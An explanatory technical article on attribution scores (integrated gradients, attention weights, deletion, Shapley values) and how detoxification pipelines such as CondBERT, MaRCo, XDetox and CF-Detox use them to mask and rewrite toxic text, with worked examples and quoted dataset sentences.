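# Attribution scores inside training pipelines: how unfaithful explanations reach the training data, and how to test them

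## What attribution scores are and how they enter training

Attribution methods explain individual outputs of machine learning models. Given a text and a classifier's output for it, an attribution method assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) an attribution score, which estimates how much the token contributed to the output. Researchers built these methods to help people examine opaque models, but some newer systems use the scores to choose which words of a text to cut and rewrite. The rewritten text can then be used to train another model.

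In an invented example, a toxicity classifier assigns the sentence "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays" a 0.91 probability of being toxic. This is the source classifier, the model whose output the scores explain. An attribution method then scores the nine words: 0.79 for "idiot", 0.05 for "only", and close to zero for the rest. The pipeline selects the highest-scoring tokens, here just "idiot", as the mask. A language model replaces the masked text, a step called infilling, and produces "Only an accountant would close the library on Sundays." The classifier's toxicity estimate falls to 0.08. The original and the rewrite become a training pair for a second model, which learns to produce the rewrite when given the original.

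If "library" had received the top score instead, infilling might have produced "Only an idiot would close the window on Sundays", which keeps the insult but loses the original subject. Unless a filter removed that pair, the second model would learn from it just as readily.

The replacement operator is what goes in place of a removed token, which can be nothing, a mask symbol, or infilled text. A size-matched random mask is a control that covers the same number of tokens as the score-based mask, but with the tokens chosen at random. If it cleans up the text equally well, the scores added nothing. An independent judge is a classifier or human rater that played no part in choosing or filtering the edits. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) steered their rewrites with one toxicity classifier, graded them with another, and had five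 people rank the results.

In this field, "attribution" can also mean tracing a model's behaviour back to its training documents. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) computes scores of this kind for the tokens in those documents. The scores discussed here are for the input given to the classifier.

### Four ways to score a token

Let f be the source classifier's toxicity output for a text. A gradient measures how fast f changes when one input number changes slightly. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so a token's score combines the gradients ∂f/∂xᵢ over its list. Plain gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 took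 the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that is already close to certain can sit on just such a plateau. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, this can be all-zero embeddings), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the plateau function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the formula gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

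The model already computes attention weights, so using them as scores takes no extra computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position draws information from the other positions in proportion to these weights. BERT-type classifiers put a special marker at the start of the text and predict the label from that position. A common method therefore sets scoreᵢ = A₀ᵢ, the weight from the marker (position 0) to token i. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, take this weight from one layer and one attention head, while Bhan and colleagues average it over all heads of the last layer. Researchers dispute whether such weights measure importance at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found them frequently uncorrelated with gradient measures.

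The most direct procedure deletes one token, runs the classifier again and records the drop:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Deleting "idiot" from the library sentence lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.12, which gives the score of 0.79. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a similar score, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when a word is deleted. The score is negative when the model does better without the word. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 with the paper's sentiment model in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise.

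One-at-a-time deletion fails when either of two words is enough to produce the label. If a text contains two insults and either alone makes it toxic, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this problem. They are computed by adding the tokens to an empty text one after another, in every possible order, and averaging the change in f when token i is added. Whichever insult is added first causes the change, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Computing Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of tokens, which means 512 subsets for the nine-word sentence and more than eight million for a 23-token post. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

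Integrated gradients, deletion and Shapley values all need some stand-in for an absent token, and the choice of stand-in affects the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assign ½ to each input from the baseline (0, 0), but assign all the credit to x₂ from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct for their own baselines. In a rewriting pipeline, the stand-in used for scoring (say, all-zero embeddings) may differ from what the replacement operator later inserts. A token can therefore matter a great deal compared with a blank but hardly at all compared with the word that infilling puts there.

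Because there are so many choices, attribution scores for the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against trusting a ranking of the words in a sentence because it looks right, even when two methods disagree and one must be chosen. They separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. For attribution scores, faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well they match what a person would have marked.

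Suppose the source classifier learned from a forum where comments opening with "Only a..." nearly always ended in an insult, so its output for the library sentence depends mostly on "only" and hardly at all on "idiot". Scores that peak at "idiot" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while faithful scores would peak at "only" and look absurd.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model produced its output. They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. The obvious quality check on a rewriting pipeline,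 reading a few dozen masks to see whether they look sensible, therefore tests only plausibility.

Measurements on real classifiers support the distinction, though less cleanly than the definitions suggest. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 social media posts and had annotators highlight the words that justified a "hateful" or "offensive" label, an average of about 5.5 words per post. Muscato and colleagues later trained classifiers on these highlights and compared the classifiers' attention weights with the human marks. A classifier trained to direct its attention to the marked words scored 0.539 on a measure of overlap with them, while one trained first to predict hidden highlights and then to predict the labels scored 0.141.

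Two standard faithfulness tests rank the two classifiers' attribution scores in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. A larger drop is better, and the low-overlap classifier leads, 0.479 to 0.417. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain. A smaller drop is better, and the attention-trained classifier leads, −0.013 to 0.067. These results come from single training runs, so the sizes of the differences deserve little weight. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can only approach it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

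Plausibility is no more reliable as a standard. The HateXplain annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, scoring 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. How faithful it needs to be depends on what is later done with the scores.

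### Two gaps between a score and toxicity

For the classifier that depends on "only", a perfectly faithful method masks "only". Infilling might then produce "Surely an idiot would close the library on Sundays". The classifier's estimate would drop sharply, and the pair would enter the training data with the insult intact. The fault lies in the classifier, since the attribution method worked as intended.

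So a mask can be bad because the scores misdescribe the classifier (the explanation gap) or because the classifier is wrong about toxicity (the classifier gap). Mathew and colleagues describe a well-known case of the classifier gap, in which models label harmless comments as toxic because they contain words such as "gay", "black" or "muslim".

The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. A better attribution method narrows the explanation gap but does not correct a biased classifier. It may even make the classifier more harmful, because vague scores spread masks over many words, while accurate scores concentrate them on the identity term. Training the classifier on better data does not make an unfaithful attribution method faithful.

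The gaps are hard to tell apart from the outside. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, or either of these from artefacts of altering the input, so they designed integrated gradients from axioms. Rewriting pipelines have the same problem. If a mask covers a harmless word, the mask alone does not show whether the classifier used that word.

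### When a score chooses data

In the early uses of attribution, people read the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a diagnosis and can allow for the model's weaknesses. Li and colleagues presented word deletion as a tool for error analysis, where a negative score for "bonehead" is useful because a person can work out from it that the model mishandles insults inside praise. A reader can also ignore an explanation that makes no sense.

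Once a pipeline uses attribution scores to select training data, nobody inspects each case, and small differences between scores start to matter. A reader would treat scores of 0.31 and 0.30 as about the same, but a cutoff between them deletes one word and keeps the other.

The larger change is that the same mistake gets repeated across the training data. If a classifier's output depends on the word "Muslim", it probably does so in many of the posts that contain the word, so thousands of training pairs can end up with the same edit. Mistakes scattered at random over the vocabulary would partly cancel out in training, but a consistent mistake is a pattern the second model can learn. That model could start removing mentions of Muslims from polite sentences, even though it never had access to the scores that led to the edits.

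Bhan and colleagues list cleaning language-model training data among the uses of automatic toxicity tools, but they also warn that running a detoxification system without people in the loop is particularly risky. In one of their examples, the system replaced an obscenity with "hell", as intended, but also changed "you" to "they". A moderator would change the pronoun back, but a model trained on pairs like this one would learn to alter whom a sentence addresses.

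Attribution scores can enter training in several ways. They can be part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as in the classifier whose training pulled attention towards human highlights. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward that grades its output, token scores can set or distribute the reward. Scores can also guide data augmentation, which creates extra training texts by altering the high-scoring words in existing ones. Finally, they can determine which parts of a text are masked. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) uses a classifier to mask the tokens of a toxic sentence step by step until the sentence no longer counts as toxic, which produces a corpus of matched sentences. *CMD* (2023) prepares training text by masking every segment with a toxicity rating above 0.5, but these ratings come from Perspective API,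 an outside toxicity-scoring service, and measure the toxicity of the segment itself instead of its contribution to a larger output.

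## How detoxification methods use scores to choose words

### Deletion in style transfer

Detoxification methods took masking and infilling from text style transfer, the task of changing one property of a sentence, such as its sentiment, while keeping the rest. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) deletes the words that carry the old style, retrieves a similar sentence that has the new one, and writes a new sentence from the remaining words and the retrieved sentence's style words. Retrieval helps the replacement fit because negative sentences that resemble "The chicken was..." are more likely to contain "bland" than "rude". The method chooses which words to delete by their frequency, so a word that is far more common in negative reviews than in positive ones counts as negative wherever it appears.

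Later editing methods used a classifier to choose which words to delete. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) searches a BERT-type classifier for one combination of layer and attention head that encodes style, and uses that head's weights as importance scores. Given "The restaurant was big and spacious", it should delete "big" and "spacious". Human annotators judged whether the method had deleted all the style words and whether it had deleted any others. This tests plausibility but doesn't show whether the classifier relied on those words. In *Mask and Infill*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) mask the sentiment words and fill the gaps with a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. In *XDetox*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) list *Mask and Infill* among the methods that use attention weights to choose which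 words to mask.

*Stable Style Transformer* (2020) raises two objections to choosing words by their attention weights. Doing so limits the classifier to models with self-attention, regardless of their accuracy, and it is unclear whether a word's attention weight is proportional to the style it carries. The paper's own editor uses deletion scores instead. A preset parameter determines when the old style counts as gone and deletion stops.

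### CondBERT's word weights

CondBERT applies the same design to toxicity, but with fixed word weights. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, first train a logistic regression to separate toxic from neutral texts, drawing on a collection of 163,187 social media posts, 19% of them toxic. The regression ignores word order and learns one weight per vocabulary word:

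log-odds of "toxic" = constant + sum of the weights of the words in the text

CondBERT masks every word whose regression weight exceeds a preset threshold. BERT then proposes replacements, and CondBERT uses the regression weights again to lower the probability of candidates with high toxicity weights. It can also replace one word with several. It builds these phrases token by token and ranks them by the harmonic mean of the token probabilities, so a single very unlikely token gives the whole phrase a low rank. CondBERT makes one pass and does not check whether the finished sentence is still toxic.

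Deleting a word changes the log-odds by exactly its weight, so the weights are a fully faithful explanation of the source classifier. The weakness is in the classifier, which gives "idiot" the same weight in an insult as in an apology for one. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that the classifier misses altogether: "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist reference to slavery in which no single word is rude. CondBERT returned the sentence unchanged.

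### MaRCo: disagreement between two language models

Hallinan and colleagues' own method, MaRCo (for "mask and replace with context"), replaced "cotton" with "up". It uses no toxicity classifier. Instead it runs three copies of BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text. The base copy stays as it is, the "expert" has further training on a million non-toxic comments, and the "anti-expert" has further training on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. To score token i, MaRCo hides it and has the expert and the anti-expert each predict what belongs in the gap. If P⁺ and P⁻ are their probabilities over the vocabulary, the score is

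dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺)

where KL(A‖B), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, sums A(v) × log(A(v)/B(v)) over all words v. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. (The paper calls dᵢ a Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula it prints is this plain average.) MaRCo divides every dᵢ by the mean and masks the tokens above a threshold, which Lee and colleagues set to 1.2 when they reran the method. A token therefore needs a disagreement at least 20% above average.

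This score depends only on the words around a position, because the original word is hidden during the calculation. In "Only an ___ would close the library on Sundays", the anti-expert would presumably favour an insult and the expert something milder, so the position would score high whether the original word was "idiot" or "accountant". The relative threshold adds to the problem, because even a polite sentence usually has some tokens that score well above its average. MaRCo will therefore mask some harmless words, and it relies on the infilling step to restore them.

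That step combines the logits of the three models, the raw scores from which a language model calculates its word probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The expert and anti-expert receive the masked sentence, but the base model receives the original, so it gives a high score to copying each word.

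Suppose MaRCo has masked "library" and "idiot", and both α's are 1. Each candidate word's total is then its base-model logit plus the expert's logit minus the anti-expert's. For the first gap, let the base model's logits be 6 for "library" and 1 for "window", the expert's 1.0 and 1.2, and the anti-expert's 0.9 and 1.1. The totals are 6.1 and 1.1, so MaRCo restores "library". For the second gap, let the base model's logits be 6 for "idiot" and 1 for "accountant", the expert's −2 and 3, and the anti-expert's 4 and 0. The totals are 0 and 4, so MaRCo replaces "idiot" with "accountant".

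The safeguard is weaker in practice than in this example. Lee and colleagues ran MaRCo with α₁ between 4.25 and 5 and α₂ at 1.5, so a modest preference in the expert can override the copy. One of their test sentences included the words "this country is ruined all because of diversity and gaydom". MaRCo rewrote it as "This is ruined all because of Trump and Russia."

### XDetox: scores from a toxicity classifier

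Lee and colleagues argue that earlier methods mask non-toxic words because they ignore how a model reaches its decision. XDetox keeps MaRCo's infilling but uses attribution scores to choose which words to mask. It computes the scores by applying DecompX to a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. DecompX splits the classifier's internal vectors into one part per input token, carries the parts separately through the layers, and uses the results to calculate how much each token contributed for or against each label.

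XDetox masks every token whose toxic contribution exceeds a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and, for each dataset, chose the one that best balanced toxicity, fluency and preserved content. They used 0.25 for MAgr (quotes from a blog about microaggressions) and SBF (offensive posts from Social Bias Frames), 0.2 for DynaHate (hate speech that people wrote to get past a classifier) and 0.15 for Jigsaw (toxic online comments). They had no validation set for Jigsaw, so they seem to have tuned that threshold on the test texts.

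The infilling step then generates three candidate sentences. XDetox runs DecompX on each, adds up the toxic contributions of all its tokens, and outputs the candidate with the lowest sum. If the contributions add up to the classifier's output, as they should in a complete decomposition, this is the candidate that the classifier rates least toxic, so the reranking may depend little on the explanation.

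Lee and colleagues measured the results with Perspective API, which played no part in the edits. Mean toxicity on the test texts was as follows (lower is better):

| Dataset | Original | CondBERT | MaRCo | XDetox without reranking | XDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAgr | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| SBF | 0.342 | 0.207 | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| DynaHate | 0.555 | 0.296 | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
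| Jigsaw | 0.738 | 0.199 | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.189 |

XDetox reaches lower toxicity than MaRCo, at 0.105 versus 0.141 on the microaggressions and 0.197 versus 0.261 on DynaHate. Most of the gain comes from the new masks, since the version without reranking already reaches 0.110 and 0.209. On all four datasets, XDetox's rewrites share more word sequences with the originals than MaRCo's do, so heavier cutting does not seem to explain the gain.

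These figures can be compared only with others in the same table, because the same service rated the same sentences differently at different times. On the same DynaHate test set, Hallinan and colleagues had earlier measured 0.277 for MaRCo and 0.578 for the unedited texts, which Lee and colleagues measured at 0.555.

The experiment cannot show that better scores caused the gain, because XDetox changed the source model along with the scoring method. MaRCo's masks come from two language models, while XDetox's come from a trained toxicity classifier. XDetox also had a threshold tuned for each dataset, while MaRCo's stayed at 1.2. Lee and colleagues stress that XDetox shares its infilling with MaRCo and its classifier with ParaGeDi, a baseline that paraphrases whole sentences under the guidance of a toxicity-conditioned language model, but no baseline shares both. The paper has no comparison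 that isolates the scores by keeping the RoBERTa classifier and the infilling fixed and replacing DecompX with another scoring method or a size-matched random mask.

The Jigsaw row is another reason for caution. CondBERT, whose word weights don't depend on context, reaches 0.199 on that dataset, practically the same as XDetox without reranking, although CondBERT's sentences are less fluent. Explicit swearing is common in Jigsaw, and a list of bad words finds most of it.

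Human raters on a crowdsourcing site also preferred XDetox, though in several comparisons the winner led by three percentage points or less. The raters compared rewrites only for toxicity and fluency, so a rewrite could change the subject without being marked down. Some rewrites were fluent and inoffensive but did change the subject. "Isn't AIDS just like a black and gay problem?" became "Isn't it just like a traffic and parking problem?", and a complaint about a country ruined by diversity became "this country is great all because of diversity and inclusion". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites sometimes lose the original meaning despite scoring high on automatic measures of preserved content.

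### CF-Detox: editing until the label flips

XDetox selects all its masks at once, whereas CF-Detox, the method of Bhan and colleagues, edits step by step, checking the classifier's output as it goes. CF-Detox treats a detoxified text as a counterfactual, a slightly changed input that flips the classifier's label. The classifier is either BERT or the smaller DistilBERT, trained on public toxic-comment data to an accuracy of 94.1% and 90.2% respectively.

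In the main experiments KernelSHAP scores the tokens, though attention weights and integrated gradients gave similar results. The search masks high-scoring tokens first, has a masked language model suggest replacements, and keeps several of the best partial rewrites in play, a procedure known as beam search. It ranks each rewrite x′ of the original x by a cost:

c(x′, x) = −( p(non-toxic | x′) − 0.3 × d(x′, x) ), with d(x′, x) = ½ × (1 − s(x′, x))

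The source classifier gives the probability p, and s is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, which is 1 when the representations are the same. The search looks for a low cost and stops when the classifier's label changes to non-toxic.

The rewrite with "accountant" has a non-toxic probability of 0.92. If its similarity to the original is 0.8, then d is 0.1 and the cost is −(0.92 − 0.03) = −0.89. A bland sentence with almost no connection to the original might have a probability of 0.99 and a similarity of 0.2, for a cost of −(0.99 − 0.12) = −0.87. The faithful rewrite has the lower cost, but only by 0.02. As long as s is not negative, the distance penalty cannot exceed 0.15, so the formula does little to protect content. The stopping rule probably protects it more, because the search stops changing words once the label has flipped. On DynaHate, 95% of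 the rewrites changed five tokens or fewer.

Errors in the scores also affect the two methods differently. XDetox misses a toxic word whose score is below the threshold. CF-Detox has no threshold and uses the scores only to order the edits, so it will still reach that word unless the label flips first. By then it may have changed harmless words that ranked higher, which is why Bhan and colleagues add a refinement step to undo unnecessary edits.

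They compared the BERT version with three other methods, using a separate classifier as judge. Each cell gives the percentage of rewrites judged non-toxic, then the content preserved, measured as similarity to the original on a scale up to 100:

| Dataset | CondBERT | MaRCo | ParaGeDi | CF-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 92.3 / 68.8 | 70.2 / 68.4 | 89.9 / 71.2 | 82.9 / 86.4 |
| MAgr | 98.1 / 66.2 | 82.1 / 65.2 | 91.6 / 78.4 | 95.1 / 84.6 |
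| SBF | 95.9 / 75.6 | 70.2 / 74.7 | 91.7 / 75.6 | 87.6 / 90.2 |

CF-Detox preserves the most content on every dataset, and CondBERT removes the most toxicity. CF-Detox may preserve more content but remove less toxicity because it stops editing once the classifier's label flips. This leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, but a text that one classifier only barely labels non-toxic can still be labeled toxic by another.

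The table also reverses an earlier ranking. In the results of both Hallinan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, Perspective API rated MaRCo's rewrites less toxic than CondBERT's on all three of these datasets. Bhan and colleagues' judge rated CondBERT's rewrites much less toxic on all three. The human ratings differ between studies in the same way. Hallinan and colleagues' raters called MaRCo's version the less toxic one 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's, while the five raters in the later study ranked CondBERT's rewrites least toxic on DynaHate and MAgr.

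The choice of texts may explain part of the difference. Bhan and colleagues kept only texts that a classifier had already labelled toxic, which favours open insults, and CondBERT also beat MaRCo on the openly abusive Jigsaw comments. The ranking of these methods depends on the judge and the sample, so a small lead on one measure is weak evidence that a method is better.

### Which methods feed training

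In the experiments above, nobody trained a second model on the output of CondBERT, MaRCo, XDetox or CF-Detox, so the results measure the quality of the rewritten sentences but not what a model would learn from them. Three other methods pass their token choices on to a later stage, each in a different way.

*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* builds its parallel corpus with a greedy masker. Its source classifier was trained on data that mention protected groups equally often in toxic and non-toxic contexts, as a precaution against the classifier gap. In each round, the masker masks each remaining token in turn and keeps the mask that lowers the toxicity probability most. It repeats this until the probability is below 0.25, and discards the sentence if its similarity to the original begins to decay. Three masks in a 20-token sentence take 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 classifier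 runs. The method doesn't fill in the masked tokens, so the "non-toxic" half of each pair still contains mask symbols.

The paper shows four randomly chosen pairs, and two contain visible errors. In "you can't be this stupid oh right this is oregon", the masker hid "oh" as well as "stupid". In "your defense of trump is simply pathetic really pathetic", it hid only the first "pathetic", presumably because the probability had already dropped far enough.

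BERT converts both halves of each of these pairs into vectors, and principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors, extracts the directions in which the halves typically differ. Subtracting those directions from a sentence's vector is supposed to remove its toxicity, without training a rewriter or a language model on the pairs. Among 1,000 toxic sentences from the Civil Comments dataset, the number that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 834 to 0. The number of non-toxic sentences it wrongly labelled toxic also fell, from 300 out of 1,000 to 0, so it was labelling everything non-toxic. The paper argues that the method tolerates some bad masks because principal component analysis filters out noise. That is reasonable for scattered errors, but a harmless word that the masker hides consistently could become part of the "toxic" directions.

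Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, also look for toxic directions, but inside the language model whose output they want to change. They have the model continue 2,000 prompts likely to draw toxic text and score each continuation with a toxicity classifier. A token counts as toxic if deleting it lowers the score by at least 0.5. For each such token they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to h, the model's last internal vector before it predicts the token. The 1,024 main directions among these gradients form the toxic subspace. While the model generates text, the method weakens the part of h that lies in that subspace:

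h_new = h − β × P × h

P projects h onto the subspace, and β sets the strength. No weights change, so the token labels affect the model's output without any training.

With β = 0.5, average toxicity on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B fell from 50.39% to 31.39%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.71 to 9.19. On the smaller GPT-2 Medium, toxicity only fell from 54.25% to 53.93%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, but the size of its internal vectors is a simpler explanation. These vectors have exactly 1,024 dimensions, so if the 1,024 directions span all of them, P × h is just h, and the method with its setting of β = 0.1 multiplies the whole vector by 0.9. That shrinks every logit by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

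Mistral-7B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and the subspace takes up a quarter of them. Its size could explain why moving the labelling threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 changed toxicity by at most 0.3 points, since so large a subspace may come out much the same whichever tokens are used to build it. Alternatively, the labels may be robust. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

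*CMD* is the only one of these methods that trains language models on masked and infilled text. An appendix describes masking by Perspective API's ratings, but the main experiments use Segment-CNN, a small detector trained on those ratings. It scores segments of two tokens, and the pipeline masks those that score 0.3 or more. Lengthening segments from one token to three lowered the reported toxicity from 0.202 to 0.145, but it also lowered similarity to the original text from 0.831 to 0.734.

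GENIUS, a model that expands fragments into full text, fills the gaps. If the result is still toxic or has drifted from the original meaning, the pipeline tries again, and it discards the text after five failed attempts. A language model then writes several continuations of the cleaned text. The least toxic continuation becomes the target, and toxic ones serve as negative examples in an additional loss term.

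Each toxic training example contains the original text, a statement that it is toxic, the masked version, the cleaned version and the continuation, in that order. The model therefore learns to write the masks too. If the detector masks a harmless phrase, the model learns to reproduce both the decision to mask that phrase and the bad rewrite.

The training set has 15,000 examples, 10,000 of them toxic. The main measure is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Training on this set lowered that share from 31.1% to 5.5% for GPT2-XL, and from 80.5% to 17.0% on toxic prompts alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell from 26.25% to 4.3%. These effects are large, but they reflect the whole pipeline, including the selected continuations and the extra loss term. There is no version with random masks for comparison.

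They also aren't evidence about attribution, because Segment-CNN's ratings, like Perspective API's, are not attribution scores. The greedy masker and the subspace method do use attribution scores, but neither trains a language model on edited text. None of the methods described here uses attribution scores to rewrite text and then trains a language model on the rewrites.

Newer datasets are often built without the scores. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write detoxified versions of hate speech directly, trained a BART rewriter on the resulting 8,276 pairs, and used CondBERT and ParaGeDi as baselines. CMD similarly used ChatGPT to produce the data for each step of its pipeline. GPT2-XL trained on ChatGPT's data wrote more fluent text (a perplexity of 26.6 against 30.4), but its worst continuations were slightly more toxic on average (0.21 against 0.18).

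## Why attribution scores can point to the wrong words

A pipeline that masks the highest-scoring words relies on the classifier's output depending more on those words than on the others. An attribution method can follow its formula exactly and still score the wrong words highest, because no formula directly measures how the output would change if a chosen set of words were removed. Each type of error comes from a particular step in the calculation and produces its own kind of bad mask.

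### Two insults, either one sufficient

Suppose a post contains the insults "idiot" and "moron", and the source classifier gives it a toxicity of 0.95. Deleting either insult lowers the toxicity to 0.94, and deleting both lowers it to 0.05. An attribution method that deletes one word at a time therefore gives each insult a score of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. These scores add up to only 0.02, although deleting both words lowers the toxicity by 0.90.

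The resulting mask depends on the selection rule. A fixed cutoff, such as the 0.5 used by Singh and colleagues, would miss both insults. A rule that always masks the top-scoring word can do worse. If deleting "honestly" lowers the toxicity score by 0.02, the pipeline masks "honestly" and keeps the insults. A greedy masker, which rescores the text after every step, eventually masks both insults, because once one is gone the other scores 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89. By then it may also have masked several harmless words, which stay masked.

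Shapley values handle this case well. The insult added first raises the toxicity by 0.89, from 0.05 to 0.94, and the second adds 0.01. Averaging over both orders gives each insult (0.89 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.45, so a mask built from these scores covers both.

But splitting the credit gives each insult a smaller share as the number of insults grows. If four interchangeable insults split the same 0.90, each gets 0.225. A cutoff of 0.25 would mask none of them, even though the post is more abusive than the one with two.

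Text is often redundant in this way. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, trained BERT classifiers for three tasks and measured how much accuracy fell when one word was missing. It fell by 3.5 percentage points on movie-review sentences, 4.9 on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and 1.1 on reading passages of about 300 tokens. Deleting roughly half the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. The small single-word losses are only partly due to redundancy, because most words matter little to begin with.

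Redundancy also makes scores depend on the training run. If "idiot" and "moron" nearly always occur together in the training texts, one run may produce a classifier that relies on "idiot", and the next an equally accurate one that relies on "moron". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are this closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair). A ranking that is faithful to each classifier has to change between runs, so it can't be stable. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. A tie does no harm in masking as long as the mask covers both words.

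### Saturated classifiers

Gradients fail on the same kind of post. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the respective insult is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the classifier compute

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1. A small change in either input leaves f at 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting the first input also gives a score of zero, since f(0, 1) is still 1.

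Integrated gradients from a zero baseline follow the points (α, α), where f = min(1, 2α). Each input's gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each input gets a score of 1 × ½ = 0.5. The scores sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, a property called completeness. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that completeness holds only if the function is smooth enough along the path.

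The effect of saturation on the mask depends on where the saturation occurs. Many classifiers calculate an unbounded number z, the logit, and convert it into a probability p. The gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 0.95 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This shrinks every token's score in a post by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cutoff will mask fewer words in the posts that the classifier labels with the most confidence. Computing the scores from z instead of p avoids this problem.

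Saturation inside the network does more harm because it can make the ranking of words wrong. If an internal unit that responds to insults has already reached its maximum, the insults' gradients through that unit vanish, while those of other words may not. The mask then moves to the other words.

### Words that a language model can guess

Deleting a word often leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier may react to the bad grammar as well as to the missing word. Input marginalization, which another team introduced in 2020, tries to prevent this. It has BERT guess the missing word and averages the classifier's output over the guesses, weighting each by its probability:

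score = L(f(x)) − L(Σ p(w) × f(x with w in the gap))

Here w runs over the guesses, p(w) is BERT's probability for each, and L converts a probability to log-odds.

The method is flawed because BERT's guesses usually include the original word. Suppose "You are a waste of space" has a toxicity of 0.95, BERT gives "waste" a probability of 0.97, and every other guess would lower the toxicity to 0.05. The average toxicity is then 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923. Because the method has mostly compared "waste" with itself, the toxicity drops by less than 0.03, even though the classifier's output depends almost entirely on that word.

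Pham and colleagues found that such words are common. BERT predicted the exact missing word in 49% of cases on the movie reviews, 59% on the sentence pairs and 65% on the reading passages. In those cases, it assigned the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. They infer that a probability of 0.81 caps the score at about 0.19, but strictly that cap applies to the drop in probability, not in log-odds. Log-odds stretch small differences near 1, so a moderately predictable word can still score high if the classifier is very confident.

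Attribution scores reveal very little about the classifier when BERT gives a word a probability close to 1. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gave each word a probability above 0.96, and all three words scored close to zero. Pham and colleagues then randomised the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores stayed close to zero.

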